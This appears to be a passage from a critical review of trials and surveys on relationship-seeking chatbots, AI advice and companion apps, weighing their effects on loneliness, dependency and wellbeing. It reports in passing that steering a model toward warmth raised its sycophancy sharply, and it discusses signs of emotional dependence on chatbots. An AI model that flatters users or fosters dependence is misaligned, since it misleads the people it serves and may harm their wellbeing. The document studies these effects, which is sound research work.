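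The team steered the model instead of telling it in writing to be warm or cold, because users can undo a written instruction. To test this, they simulated users who asked the AI to change its manner halfway through a conversation, for instance to talk like a close friend. Models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, and strongly steered ones by less than a quarter of a point. The unsteered version (*λ* = 0) was also easy to redirect, so the main comparison is only between the two relationship-seeking versions and the two relationship-avoiding ones.

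In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations with the different versions. They found the AI more relationship-seeking at higher *λ*, while its coherence hardly changed. But the vector also increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy scores rose from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of strengths than the trial used. Some of the trial's effects may therefore come from the AI agreeing with people rather than seeking a relationship with them. The trial also cannot show whether the humour, the claimed feelings or the personal interest mattered most, because they all increased together. Separating them would require a factorial design like that of IMPROVE-2.

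Kirk and colleagues also used a language model to score 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as Llama with *λ* at 0.27 (0.21 to 0.39). The trial's moderately friendly version was somewhat friendlier than a typical 2025 model, and its colder versions were much colder. A company that made its chatbot slightly more reserved would probably see smaller effects than those in the trial.

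### A month of conversations, or just one

The team ran its studies between April and June 2025. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished. Participants talked to their AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomized the topic, either personal (health, careers and relationships) or UK policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. This made 20 conditions, but because the design was factorial, each comparison could use all the participants it applied to.

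Participants followed a fixed schedule instead of choosing how much to use the AI, which avoids the main difficulty in interpreting the ChatGPT trial. But if a friendly AI does harm by keeping people talking so long that they have less time for friends, a trial that asks everyone for a few minutes a day will miss it.

A second study recruited 1,506 people from the same pool. Each had one conversation, and 86.5% came back about a month later to answer more questions. The team again randomized the AI's friendliness, the topic and the memory setting. But it did not randomly assign people to a month of conversations or a single one, so any comparison between the two studies is observational. People who agree to log on every weekday for a month may have more free time or more interest in AI than those who sign up for one session.

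### Liking an AI and wanting it

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues tested whether relationship-seeking AI produces a milder form of this pattern.

The trials measured liking by asking people after each conversation how likeable and engaging the AI was. The main measure of wanting was a weekly question about separation distress, which asked how far people agreed that they felt sad that their conversations were finished that week. At the end, the trials also asked how likely people were to seek AI companionship in future. All these scales run from 0 to 100.

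| Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding AI | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | +7.4 points | 5.4 to 9.5 |
| Engaging | +5.4 points | 3.4 to 7.5 |
| Helpful | +0.2 points | −1.9 to 2.3 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 points | Not printed in the text (p < 0.001) |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship | +5.8 points | 3.2 to 8.5 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | −0.05 to 0.05 |
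| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations | −0.02 to 0.10 |

Participants found the friendlier versions more likeable but no more helpful. This makes the other ratings more credible, because participants who were rating an AI generously because they liked it would probably have rated it more helpful too.

The moderately friendly version, set at 0.5, scored highest for engagement, attachment, seeming like a friend and making people want AI companionship, while the friendliest version put some people off. A trial with only a very cold and a very warm chatbot would have underestimated the effects of a moderately warm one. Memory had much smaller effects. It made the AI seem slightly more like a friend, by 3.0 points, but had no detectable effect on how much people liked the AI or on their health.

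The friendlier versions lost much of their advantage over the month. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues emphasise that people tired of the friendly AI, but that accounts for only about half of the change. Ratings of the friendlier versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation, or about 3 points in all, while ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19 points per conversation as people got used to a chatbot with no small talk.

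Separation distress, by contrast, rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the friendlier ones. Based on the published coefficient, the difference between the friendlier and colder pairs grew by roughly 0.9 points a week. However, the overall rise came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose their AI. In the first three weeks, people whose conversations had "finished this week" could expect to talk to the AI again on Monday, but in the fourth week the same words meant that the conversations had ended for good. The increase could reflect this ending more than a growing attachment. The average 6-point difference between the friendlier and colder versions is easier to interpret, since everyone faced the same ending.

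### Saying goodbye

At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down. They could finish immediately or spend extra time, unpaid, saying goodbye to their AI. In the month-long trial, 44% said goodbye. They had reported far more separation distress than those who left (65.6 points against 35.9), so the weekly question seems to measure something that affects behaviour.

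But the friendlier versions did not get significantly more goodbyes overall. The moderately friendly version got the most, and the coldest also got more than expected. People may have had different reasons for saying goodbye to each. At the coldest setting, 15.8% of them felt more negative towards the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5% at the other settings. Some participants may have been attached to their AI, and others may have been polite or curious about how it would respond.

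Goodbyes were more common after a month than after a single conversation (odds ratio 2.02, 1.74 to 2.33). Kirk and colleagues describe this as "twice as likely". But if 44% said goodbye after a month, the odds ratio implies that about 28% did after one conversation, which makes a goodbye about 1.6 times as likely. Participants were not randomized between the two groups, so the difference may partly reflect who signed up for a month.

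The wish for future companionship is better evidence that the friendlier versions changed what people wanted, because the 5.8-point difference comes from a randomized comparison and adjusts for people's initial answers. Talking about personal topics instead of politics raised the same wish by 7.5 points (5.2 to 9.9). In the single-conversation study, neither friendliness nor topic had a significant effect a month later, which suggests that changing people's intentions takes repeated conversations.

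Intending to seek AI company is not the same as depending on it, because someone may want a chatbot to talk to and keep all their friends. Participants with more separation distress also expected to seek more companionship, but the trial did not randomize distress, so this link has the same weakness as the path from mediator to outcome in a mediation analysis. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that such bonds can be meaningful, but found that the studies did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

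### The dependency profile

Kirk and colleagues make a stronger claim about individuals. They estimated whether each person's liking and separation distress rose or fell over the month and sorted people into four profiles.

| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% | 59.0% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% | 41.1% |
| Total | 68.2% | 31.9% | 100% |

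They interpret the 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. To compare the versions, they calculated a number needed to harm, which is how many people would have to be exposed to something for one more person to be affected:

*number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)*

For every 23 people who used relationship-seeking AI rather than relationship-avoiding AI, about one more had the dependency profile. That is about 4.3 more people per 100 and, together with the published odds ratio of 1.28, implies rates of roughly 25% and 21%. The difference was also one in 23 for personal topics compared with political ones. Among people who had both relationship-seeking AI and personal topics, about one more in 11 had the profile than among people who had neither, or about nine more per 100.

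The first of these figures is uncertain. The team's one-sided test gave p = 0.025, which corresponds to 0.05 in a two-sided test, so a 95% interval for the difference would run from about zero to nearly nine people per 100. The number needed to harm could then be as low as 12, or too high to have any practical meaning. The evidence for the combination is stronger (p = 0.002).

It is less clear that people with this profile were harmed. The profiles depend on whether each line slopes up or down, not on how steeply. Someone whose liking fell by one point in a month and whose sadness rose by one point counts as showing signals of dependency, just like someone who came to dread being without the AI. Kirk and colleagues ran sensitivity analyses on the size of the slopes, but their headline figures use only direction.

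Chance would also put many people in this group. Liking fell for 41.1% of participants and separation distress rose for 68.2%. If the two changes were independent, about 28% of participants (0.411 × 0.682) would show both, but only 23.0% did. Separation distress rose for 77% of the people whose liking rose, but for only 56% of those whose liking fell. So liking and wanting mostly moved together, as they do with ordinary pleasures. A few participants may still have come to crave an AI they no longer enjoyed, but 23% is not an estimate of how many.

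The comparison between versions is fairer, because the researchers randomized the versions and the same crude sorting applied to everyone. But a difference could arise without any dependency. Suppose that liking falls for 45% of people with a friendly AI, because its novelty wears off, and for 37% of people with a cold one. Separation distress rises for 68% of each group, mostly because the study is ending. If the two changes are unrelated, 31% of the first group and 25% of the second will have the dependency profile, which gives a number needed to harm of about 18.

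A better test would directly count how many people in each group had cut down on seeing friends, lost sleep, or tried and failed to stop using the AI. Researchers could then use those counts to calculate the number needed to harm.

### Effects on health

The trial found no sign that friendlier AI improved or harmed participants' emotional or social health over four weeks. Kirk and colleagues scored both by combining answers to questionnaires on depression and anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. The interval for emotional health excludes a difference of more than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction, or about 0.3 points on the PHQ-9 if its standard deviation is 6. Few of the trials described so far could rule out effects this small.

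People felt a little better immediately after talking to a friendlier version, by 2.5 points (1.4 to 3.7), but this advantage also shrank over the month. A company that tested its chatbot by asking users how they felt after each conversation would therefore have chosen a friendlier version, but its users would have been no healthier a month later.

As in the ChatGPT trial, everyone used a chatbot, so this finding applies only to the difference between friendly and cold AI. In the month-long trial, people who discussed personal topics unexpectedly ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (−0.06 standard deviations, −0.11 to −0.01). Either the personal conversations had done some harm or the political ones had done some good. To interpret this result, the researchers used the single-conversation study, which comes closest to having a group without AI.

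People who discussed personal topics for a month were no better or worse off than people who had a single conversation (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.07), while those who discussed politics were better off by 0.09 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues concluded that personal conversations may be an "opportunity cost rather than direct harm", meaning that people could have spent the time on something better. But this conclusion depends on a comparison that was not randomized, and people who commit to a month of daily sessions might have been doing better anyway. It is also not obvious why debating policy with an AI would improve anyone's emotional health.

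The current version of the paper also seems to misprint the interval around 0.09, giving it as 0.08 to 0.25. An interval from this kind of analysis should have the estimate in the middle, but the middle of that range is about 0.17. The estimate is probably right, because the gap between 0.09 and 0.01 is close to the 0.06 found in the randomized comparison. If the interval were as wide as the one for personal topics, it would run from about 0.03 to 0.15.

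### Who became more attached

Heavy AI users scored 11.4 points higher on separation distress and 19.9 points higher on wanting future companionship than people who had rarely or never used AI. Religious participants also reported more distress than secular ones. People with poorer social health at the start found the AI less engaging but were keener to seek AI companionship later.

Kirk and colleagues describe these groups as more susceptible, but the figures compare different people across all versions of the AI, and a heavy AI user might report missing any chatbot. If relationship-seeking had a stronger effect on these groups, the gap between a companion-like AI and the other versions would be wider for them than for everyone else. The researchers ran 104 tests for such differences, counting an AI as companion-like if it was friendly and discussed personal topics. None of the results was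 statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

This result is disappointing for a realist evaluator. The trial gives no good reason to think that a friendly manner is safe for most people and risky only for the lonely. But it does not prove that everyone responds alike, because detecting differences between people takes far more participants than detecting an average effect.

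### A trial of personal advice

People can also rely on an AI by acting on its advice. In another trial from the UK AI Security Institute, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested how often people do this and whether it makes them feel better. They recruited a representative British sample of 2,302 adults for one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular ChatGPT models.

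Participants first chose health, careers or relationships as their subject. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions. In eight of these, GPT-4o discussed the chosen subject, and the conditions covered every combination of three features: extra safety instructions, specific instead of general advice, and access to what participants had told the researchers about themselves. In the ninth, the control, participants chatted with GPT-4o about their hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered a follow-up survey.

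By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies, a difference of 16 percentage points (10 to 22). GPT-4o had given the hobbies group suggestions too. These figures are self-reported, and someone who had already planned to see a doctor may count doing so as following advice.

Access to personal information raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. The other two features had no detectable effect. People also seemed about as willing to follow advice when more was at stake, and 62% of those who rated their problem as very severe said they had followed it. Luettgau and colleagues worry that users do not adjust their trust to the possible consequences. But the researchers did not randomize the stakes, and people with serious problems may have got better advice or needed it more. Other evidence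 suggests that people do not follow AI blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

Although people readily followed the AI's advice, they ended up no better off than people who had chatted about hobbies. The team combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score, on which one unit is roughly a standard deviation. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (−0.15 to −0.03), after adjusting for starting scores. Two to three weeks later, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04). At that point, people whose AI had their personal information did slightly better than people whose AI did not, but no better than the hobby group.

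The paper's full title says that AI advice "does not improve their well-being", which is a slightly stronger claim than the design supports. Personal advice was no better than small talk with the same model, but this trial also had no group without a chatbot. Wellbeing returned to about its starting level in both groups, so a lasting benefit is unlikely but not ruled out.

People who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who had not, by 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15), but in the hobby group the difference was 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28). Advice about a hobby is unlikely to do more for someone's wellbeing than advice about their marriage, so these differences are weak evidence that the advice worked. A simpler explanation is that people who are ready to make changes both follow suggestions and feel better, or that people who like to give encouraging answers do so on every questionnaire.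 Limbic's researchers had no similar group to check for this when they compared people who chose guided sessions with everyone else.

The hobby group was also useful for judging harm. In every condition, about 6 to 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short scales of depression or anxiety, or crossed the threshold for a possible disorder. Because the rate was similar among people who had talked about their hobbies, the AI's advice probably did not cause the decline.

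Luettgau and colleagues had another program check each of GPT-4o's messages and replace any that seemed harmful. When they later reviewed the flagged messages, they judged 0.09% of all messages potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one. The results therefore apply to a filtered version of GPT-4o, just as Therabot's results apply to a chatbot supervised by staff. Two of the ten authors, Max Rollwage and Keno Juechems, worked on the study while at Limbic, which sells a specialised alternative to general chatbots. That is some reason to look closely at the finding that a general chatbot did not help, though the randomized comparison is sound.

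A single 20-minute session was too short for anyone to become dependent, and participants in the month-long trial could use the AI for only a few minutes a day. Both teams also recruited people who had signed up for paid research. Unlike many users of companion apps, most of them had not sought out an AI for company.

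## Companion chatbots and loneliness

Many users of companion apps say they are lonely. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that 19.5% of App Store reviews of Replika, one of these apps, mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of reviews of ChatGPT. Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness also had higher ratings (4.7 stars on average, against 4.0 for the rest). But users who felt no less lonely may have deleted the app without reviewing it, so the researchers' experiments are better evidence than the reviews.

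### Fifteen minutes of company

For the first experiment, the team recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and randomly assigned them to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some exchanged messages with a chatbot called Jessie, built on GPT-3. Others talked to the same chatbot after the researchers told them it was a person. The rest talked to another participant, used YouTube, or sat alone without any device. Everyone answered three questions from the UCLA Loneliness Scale before and after the 15 minutes, and the team scored the answers out of 100.

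| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Sitting alone | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Talking to Jessie and talking to a person each lowered loneliness by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. With around 50 people in each group, the team could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two. Sitting alone without a phone made people lonelier, so using it as the comparison makes an intervention look more effective, as using a waitlist can. The team also excluded 305 of the 601 people it recruited because they failed a question about the instructions, though the results were similar with these people included.

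The next experiment lasted a week. Of those who completed it, 314 talked to a newer version of Jessie for 15 minutes a day, and 362 in a control group only reported their loneliness once a day. This version ran on GPT-4 and could remember earlier conversations. On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it. A third group, which only imagined using the chatbot, predicted a smaller fall of 4.4 points, so people were probably not just reporting the relief they had expected.

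The relief does not seem to have lasted until the next day. If it had, chatbot users would have begun each conversation less lonely than the control group, but their average score before conversations was 36.6, no better than the control group's 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the three days reported in the main text. Loneliness fell over the week in both groups, by about 0.9 points a day with the chatbot and 1.4 without it. The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the benefit as "momentary reductions in loneliness".

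### The case for feeling heard

De Freitas and colleagues think that companions relieve loneliness mainly by making people feel heard, meaning that someone seems to understand them and to respond with attention, empathy and respect. To test this, they randomly assigned 1,381 people to spend 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, which all ran on GPT-4 but had different instructions. One was a caring and friendly companion. Another was an assistant that could help with any topic but was formal and brief. The third would only convert units, do simple arithmetic and correct grammar.

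| | Companion | Assistant | Limited chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in loneliness | 8.7 points | 2.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Feeling heard, out of 100 | 70.6 | 24.9 | 11.5 |
| Rating of the chatbot's performance, out of 100 | 82.3 | 68.9 | 51.2 |

The underlying model was the same, so this is good evidence that a chatbot's manner affects how lonely people feel straight afterwards. The evidence that feeling heard is the reason is weaker, because it comes from a mediation analysis. The companion's advantage over the assistant was 6.6 points, and the analysis attributes 6.1 of them (3.7 to 8.5) to feeling heard. The figure is the product of two others:

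*45.8 points more heard × 0.133 points less lonely for each point ≈ 6.1*

Random assignment supports a causal interpretation of the 45.8 but not of the 0.133. Participants rated how heard they felt and rated their loneliness again at the same point, after the conversation, so someone who had cheered up for another reason may have given the chatbot credit for listening. The caring instructions probably also changed what people talked about, and that change could have reduced loneliness by itself.

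The working paper also seems to have swapped two figures for performance. It attributes 2.7 points of the companion's advantage over the assistant to better performance, and 1.2 points of its advantage over the limited chatbot. But the performance ratings differed by only 13 points in the first comparison and by 31 in the second, so the larger figure must belong to the second. If the figures are switched, feeling heard mattered about three times as much as performance in the comparison with the limited chatbot. The researchers wrote that it mattered more than six times as much.

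For the published version, the team added evidence that confiding in someone and being distracted do not explain the benefit by themselves. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the companion also reduced loneliness more than writing in a journal did. By ruling out some other explanations, these results make it more plausible that users benefit from feeling heard. But nobody has yet varied how heard users feel without also changing other aspects of the chatbot's manner.

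### Three weeks with Replika

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested a real companion app for longer. It randomly assigned 183 adults to either talk to Replika or play Wordle and other New York Times word games for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof, and both groups took part about 6.6 days a week. The games are a good comparison because they also involve typing words into an app every day but offer no company.

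Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, measured with the 20-item UCLA scale, or in social health, measured with a questionnaire about friendships, family and belonging. With about 78 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only an effect size of about 0.45 or larger, so Replika may have had a smaller effect in either direction.

Replika users reported a stronger wish for company after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but not after three. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a greater desire to connect with other people. But the questions were about whether people wanted or needed someone to talk to, support or company "right now". A higher score could mean Replika had made people more sociable, or that it had left them wanting something it could not provide.

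The researchers also propose a mechanism: the more human a chatbot seems to people, the more it affects their relationships. People who wanted company more at the start saw Replika as more humanlike. Those who saw it as more humanlike also reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends, mostly for the better. In the mediation analysis, seeing Replika as human accounted for 57% of the link between wanting company and reporting an effect.

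The word-game group gives reason to doubt this. Some members attributed a mind to the games, and the more they did so, the more they said the games had affected their relationships (the coefficient was 0.31, compared with 0.30 for Replika). Wordle is unlikely to have changed anyone's friendships by seeming human, so part of the link may come from people who give high ratings on every questionnaire. That may not fully explain it, because the link with *helpful* effects was much stronger for Replika. But the effects people reported did not show up on the social health questionnaire, where those who saw Replika as more human did not score differently.

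Four weeks after the study, 14 of 65 Replika users (22%) said they had kept using it after the study ended, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players (62%). This is some reassurance that ten minutes a day does not quickly create a habit in people who did not choose a companion app. It is little evidence about emotional dependence, because people can keep using something without depending on it emotionally. For example, 26 of the players were still playing a month later, and presumably few of them would be distressed if they had to stop playing Wordle.

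### A fellow student instead of a chatbot

A chatbot that does no better than a word game might still be worth having if the user has nobody to talk to. In 2026 Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and their colleagues at the University of British Columbia compared texting a chatbot with texting another person. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that they randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they did not know, some texted Sam, a chatbot the team had designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal.

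Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student, and by about 2% both among those who texted a chatbot named Sam and among those who wrote in a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students sent eight to ten messages a day whether they were texting a person or Sam, so effort does not explain the difference between those two groups. Students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but over two weeks loneliness fell by about the same amount in both groups.

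This result doesn't necessarily contradict the experiment in which Jessie did as well as a human stranger, because the two studies measured loneliness at different times. De Freitas and colleagues asked about it as soon as the conversation ended, while Li's team compared scores from before the study with scores on day 15. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better if researchers ask them right after they talk to a chatbot. Li's team also paired students with another new student at the same university, who might become a friend, whereas the strangers in the other study were Mechanical Turk partners who left after 15 minutes. Li's result therefore supports introducing students to each other, but is weaker evidence that a human's messages are better than a chatbot's. To test the effect of the messages alone, the team could pair students with people in another country whom they are unlikely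 to meet.

The study also complicates the case for feeling heard. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, yet only the human partners reduced loneliness. Perhaps students still did not feel heard by Sam. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that people who talk to a chatbot don't get the "sense of being known by another person". Li suggests that people also need to give support, and the students did respond in kind more often to a person than to Sam. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the team randomized the partner, and a person differs from a chatbot in many ways besides needing support.

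First-year students have plenty of people around them, and Dunn, the senior researcher, accepts that a chatbot may be more valuable to isolated older adults. There is a little evidence for this. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, China, found that people who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had few human ties. Among those users, however, those who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier. The researchers surveyed people only once, so they could not tell whether the differences in loneliness came before or after the AI use and dependence.

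PsyPost also reports a study of very lonely Chinese students. Those who used Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months than a comparison group that had only health education events, counselling and similar support. Replika users got something new and perhaps expected more from it, so this was an easier test for the chatbot than comparison with the word games or the human partner.

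### Following people for a year

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what a companion does to someone's social life over many months. Panel studies do last that long. Researchers survey the same people several times without assigning them to anything, and use the order of events as a clue to cause and effect. A common analysis fits two equations:

*lonelinessₜ₊₁ = a₁ + b₁ × lonelinessₜ + c₁ × useₜ*

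*useₜ₊₁ = a₂ + b₂ × useₜ + c₂ × lonelinessₜ*

Here *t* is one survey and *t* + 1 is the next. If *c₁* is positive, people who used chatbots more at one survey were lonelier at the next than people who had been equally lonely but used them less. If *c₂* is positive, lonelier people later used chatbots more than less lonely people who had used them equally. Both coefficients can be positive. Analysts can also measure each person against their own average, which removes lasting differences between people, such as shyness.

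In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times in a year. At each survey, between 26% and 30% had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice about life decisions as well as seeking company. People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey used chatbots socially more at the next, and people who used them socially more went on to feel more isolated. Folk told 404 Media that the two effects were small and of similar size.

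The second finding appeared when the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. Dunn argues in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that this is to be expected because social connection is a more stable trait. That may be right, but a single question is also a less reliable measure, and the researchers call their analyses exploratory. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier.

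The order of events also doesn't prove causation. Suppose a woman's closest friend starts a new relationship in March and gradually has less time for her. By May the woman spends her free evenings with a chatbot but doesn't yet feel isolated, and by September she does. The chatbot came first, but she might have felt just as isolated without it. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as breakups and house moves, but a list like this would miss a friend slowly drifting away. Folk warned against calling the pattern a "spiral" for this reason. Surveys four months apart also miss anything that comes and goes in between. PsyPost reports that only 979 of the 2,149 participants answered all four surveys, so the results could be biased if the loneliest people stopped answering.

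### Less time with other people

A chatbot could make people lonelier by taking up time they would otherwise spend with others, which researchers call displacement. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for displacement among users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and other invented personalities. They surveyed 1,182 users and about a year later reached 439 of them again, 108 of whom had stopped using the platform.

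People who used chatbots intensively at the first survey tended to do so at the second. At the second survey, heavier users also spent less time with other people in person (β = −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (β about 0.15). Zhang and colleagues multiply the two coefficients to estimate the effect of chatbot use displacing human contact. Even if the link is causal, the effect is tiny, since a person whose use was one standard deviation above average would have wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower because of less human contact.

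The researchers write that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link between chatbot use and wellbeing, but their coefficients do not support this. After they accounted for in-person contact, heavier use was still associated with lower wellbeing (coefficient −0.06). That remaining link was not statistically significant, but it is about three times as large as the part they attribute to lower in-person contact.

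A more serious problem is that the analysis of displacement takes chatbot use, in-person contact and wellbeing from the same survey, even though the study lasted a year. Someone who became depressed before that survey might see friends less and talk to a chatbot more, which would produce the same correlations. To establish the order of these changes, the researchers would need at least three surveys, measuring chatbot use in the first, time with other people in the second and wellbeing in the third.

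In a smaller study, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) followed up with 114 adults a year after they took part in a five-week experiment in 2024. People who had reported stronger motives for using AI during the experiment, whether to escape stress, for company, for fun or to get things done, scored higher on problematic, or compulsive, use a year later. What they used AI for accounted for more of this link than how often they used it. Those who used it to manage their feelings or work through difficulties scored highest. Loneliness at the start did not reliably predict problematic use, though 114 people is a small sample for detecting such a link.

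These findings support the view that amount of use is a poor sign of trouble, but they do not show that problematic use developed during the study. Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only at the end, so some people may already have had the problem when they reported their motives. The link between emotional use and problematic use is also partly built into the questionnaire. The team adapted the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which counts turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a sign of problematic use. People who use AI to manage their feelings therefore tend to score higher, even if their use is fully under control.

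The 2024 experiment could provide better evidence about cause because it randomly assigned some people to talk to an AI about personal and emotional matters every day. After five weeks, they had become more attached to the AI but no more dependent on it. Comparing the two original groups a year later would be a fair test of whether the assigned use led to problems. But only 69 people from one group and 45 from the other came back, enough to detect only effect sizes of about 0.54 or larger.

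### Whether the findings conflict

Most of these findings are compatible. A conversation with a caring chatbot makes people feel less lonely for a while, but there is no good evidence that repeating such conversations for two or three weeks makes them less lonely in general. It is not yet known whether the conversations leave people lonelier after a year.

A chat that relieves loneliness in the moment can even do harm over time. Suppose a chat lowers someone's loneliness by 6 points for two hours but replaces a phone call to a friend that would have lowered it by 1 point for two days. The chat provides 6 × 2 = 12 point-hours of relief, while the call would have provided 1 × 48 = 48. A researcher who measured loneliness right after each would prefer the chat. If the person had no friend to call, the chat would be a gain. Dunn similarly compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating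 if you are starving and have nothing else.

The explanations on offer differ in how far anyone has tested them.

| Explanation | What researchers randomized | What they only measured |
|---|---|---|
| People feel heard | Whether the chatbot was caring or impersonal | How heard people felt |
| People see the chatbot as human | Whether they heard that it was a person | How humanlike they found Replika |
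| People need to give support as well as get it | Whether the partner was a student or a chatbot | How often students responded in kind |
| Chatbots displace human contact | Nothing | Time spent with other people |

De Freitas and colleagues came closest to testing whether it matters if people think they are talking to a human. Loneliness fell by 9.9 points with the chatbot that posed as a person and by 6.8 with the one that did not. But only 37% of people believed the deception, and the team analysed only those. An unusually good conversation may have made people more likely to believe it, so the comparison is no longer fully randomized. The believers also started out lonelier, so their scores had more room to fall. The British trial of relationship-seeking AI is better evidence on this question. Its friendlier versions seemed more like a friend, but using them for a month did not improve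 people's social health.

Displacement is the explanation with the most serious implications and the weakest evidence. The Replika trial randomized access to a companion and found no loss of social health, but ten minutes of use a day is too little to displace much else. A better test would be to randomly assign a daily limit to half of the heavy users of a companion app or ChatGPT, provided researchers also recorded what people did with the extra time. The chatbot was probably displacing social contact for those who spent that time with friends, while those who watched television alone may have lost their only company.

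## SELFIE: a randomized trial and a realist evaluation of the same app

Whether a companion app harms someone may depend on who else they have to talk to. Realist evaluators look for differences of this kind. Their findings can be compared with those of a trial in the case of SELFIE, a Dutch program that researchers studied with both methods. SELFIE is a guided smartphone program that aims to raise self-esteem in young people who experienced abuse, neglect, bullying or parental conflict as children. It is not conversational AI.

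### The randomized trial

SELFIE lasts six weeks. Participants have three sessions and three email contacts with a trained mental health professional. In between, an app prompts them to practise what they have learned. They choose a more positive belief about themselves, record daily successes that support it, and rate how credible they find it. The app also has an exercise for coping with criticism.

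Reininghaus, Daemen and colleagues (2023), in *Transdiagnostic Ecological Momentary Intervention for Improving Self-Esteem in Youth*, tested the program on 174 people aged 12 to 26 with low self-esteem. They randomly assigned 85 to SELFIE plus usual care and 89 to usual care alone. Participants were 21 on average, and 89% were female. Most (81%) were already getting help from specialist mental health services. The main outcome was the score on the ten-item Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, which runs from 0 to 30, with higher scores meaning higher self-esteem.

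| Average self-esteem | Start | End of program | Six-month follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELFIE plus usual care | 18.5 | 24.0 | 24.4 |
| Usual care alone | 19.4 | 21.9 | 23.3 |
| Adjusted difference | | 2.8 points (1.5 to 4.2) | 1.8 points (0.4 to 3.2) |
| Effect size | | 0.66 | 0.42 |

Across the two later measurements, SELFIE raised self-esteem by an average of 2.3 points, an effect size of 0.54 (0.26 to 0.82). On average, the SELFIE group kept its gains and the usual-care group partly caught up, which may explain why the effect shrank. Reininghaus and colleagues instead suggest that it shrank because people lost access to the app after six weeks.

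Usual care was a fairly weak comparison. It included nothing to match SELFIE's extra sessions and attention, and nobody in that group could have a standard treatment aimed specifically at self-esteem during the six weeks. Participants also knew which group they were in. SELFIE users reported fewer general psychological symptoms (d = −0.34), but assessors who did not know which group people were in found no improvement in symptoms or functioning. Functioning may take longer to change. SELFIE has people practise describing themselves positively, so it may also have partly taught them to score higher on a self-esteem questionnaire. Reininghaus and colleagues acknowledge this risk of "teaching to the test".

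The trial tested the sessions, emails and app together, so the effect size of 0.54 does not show how much the app contributed.

### How realist evaluators work

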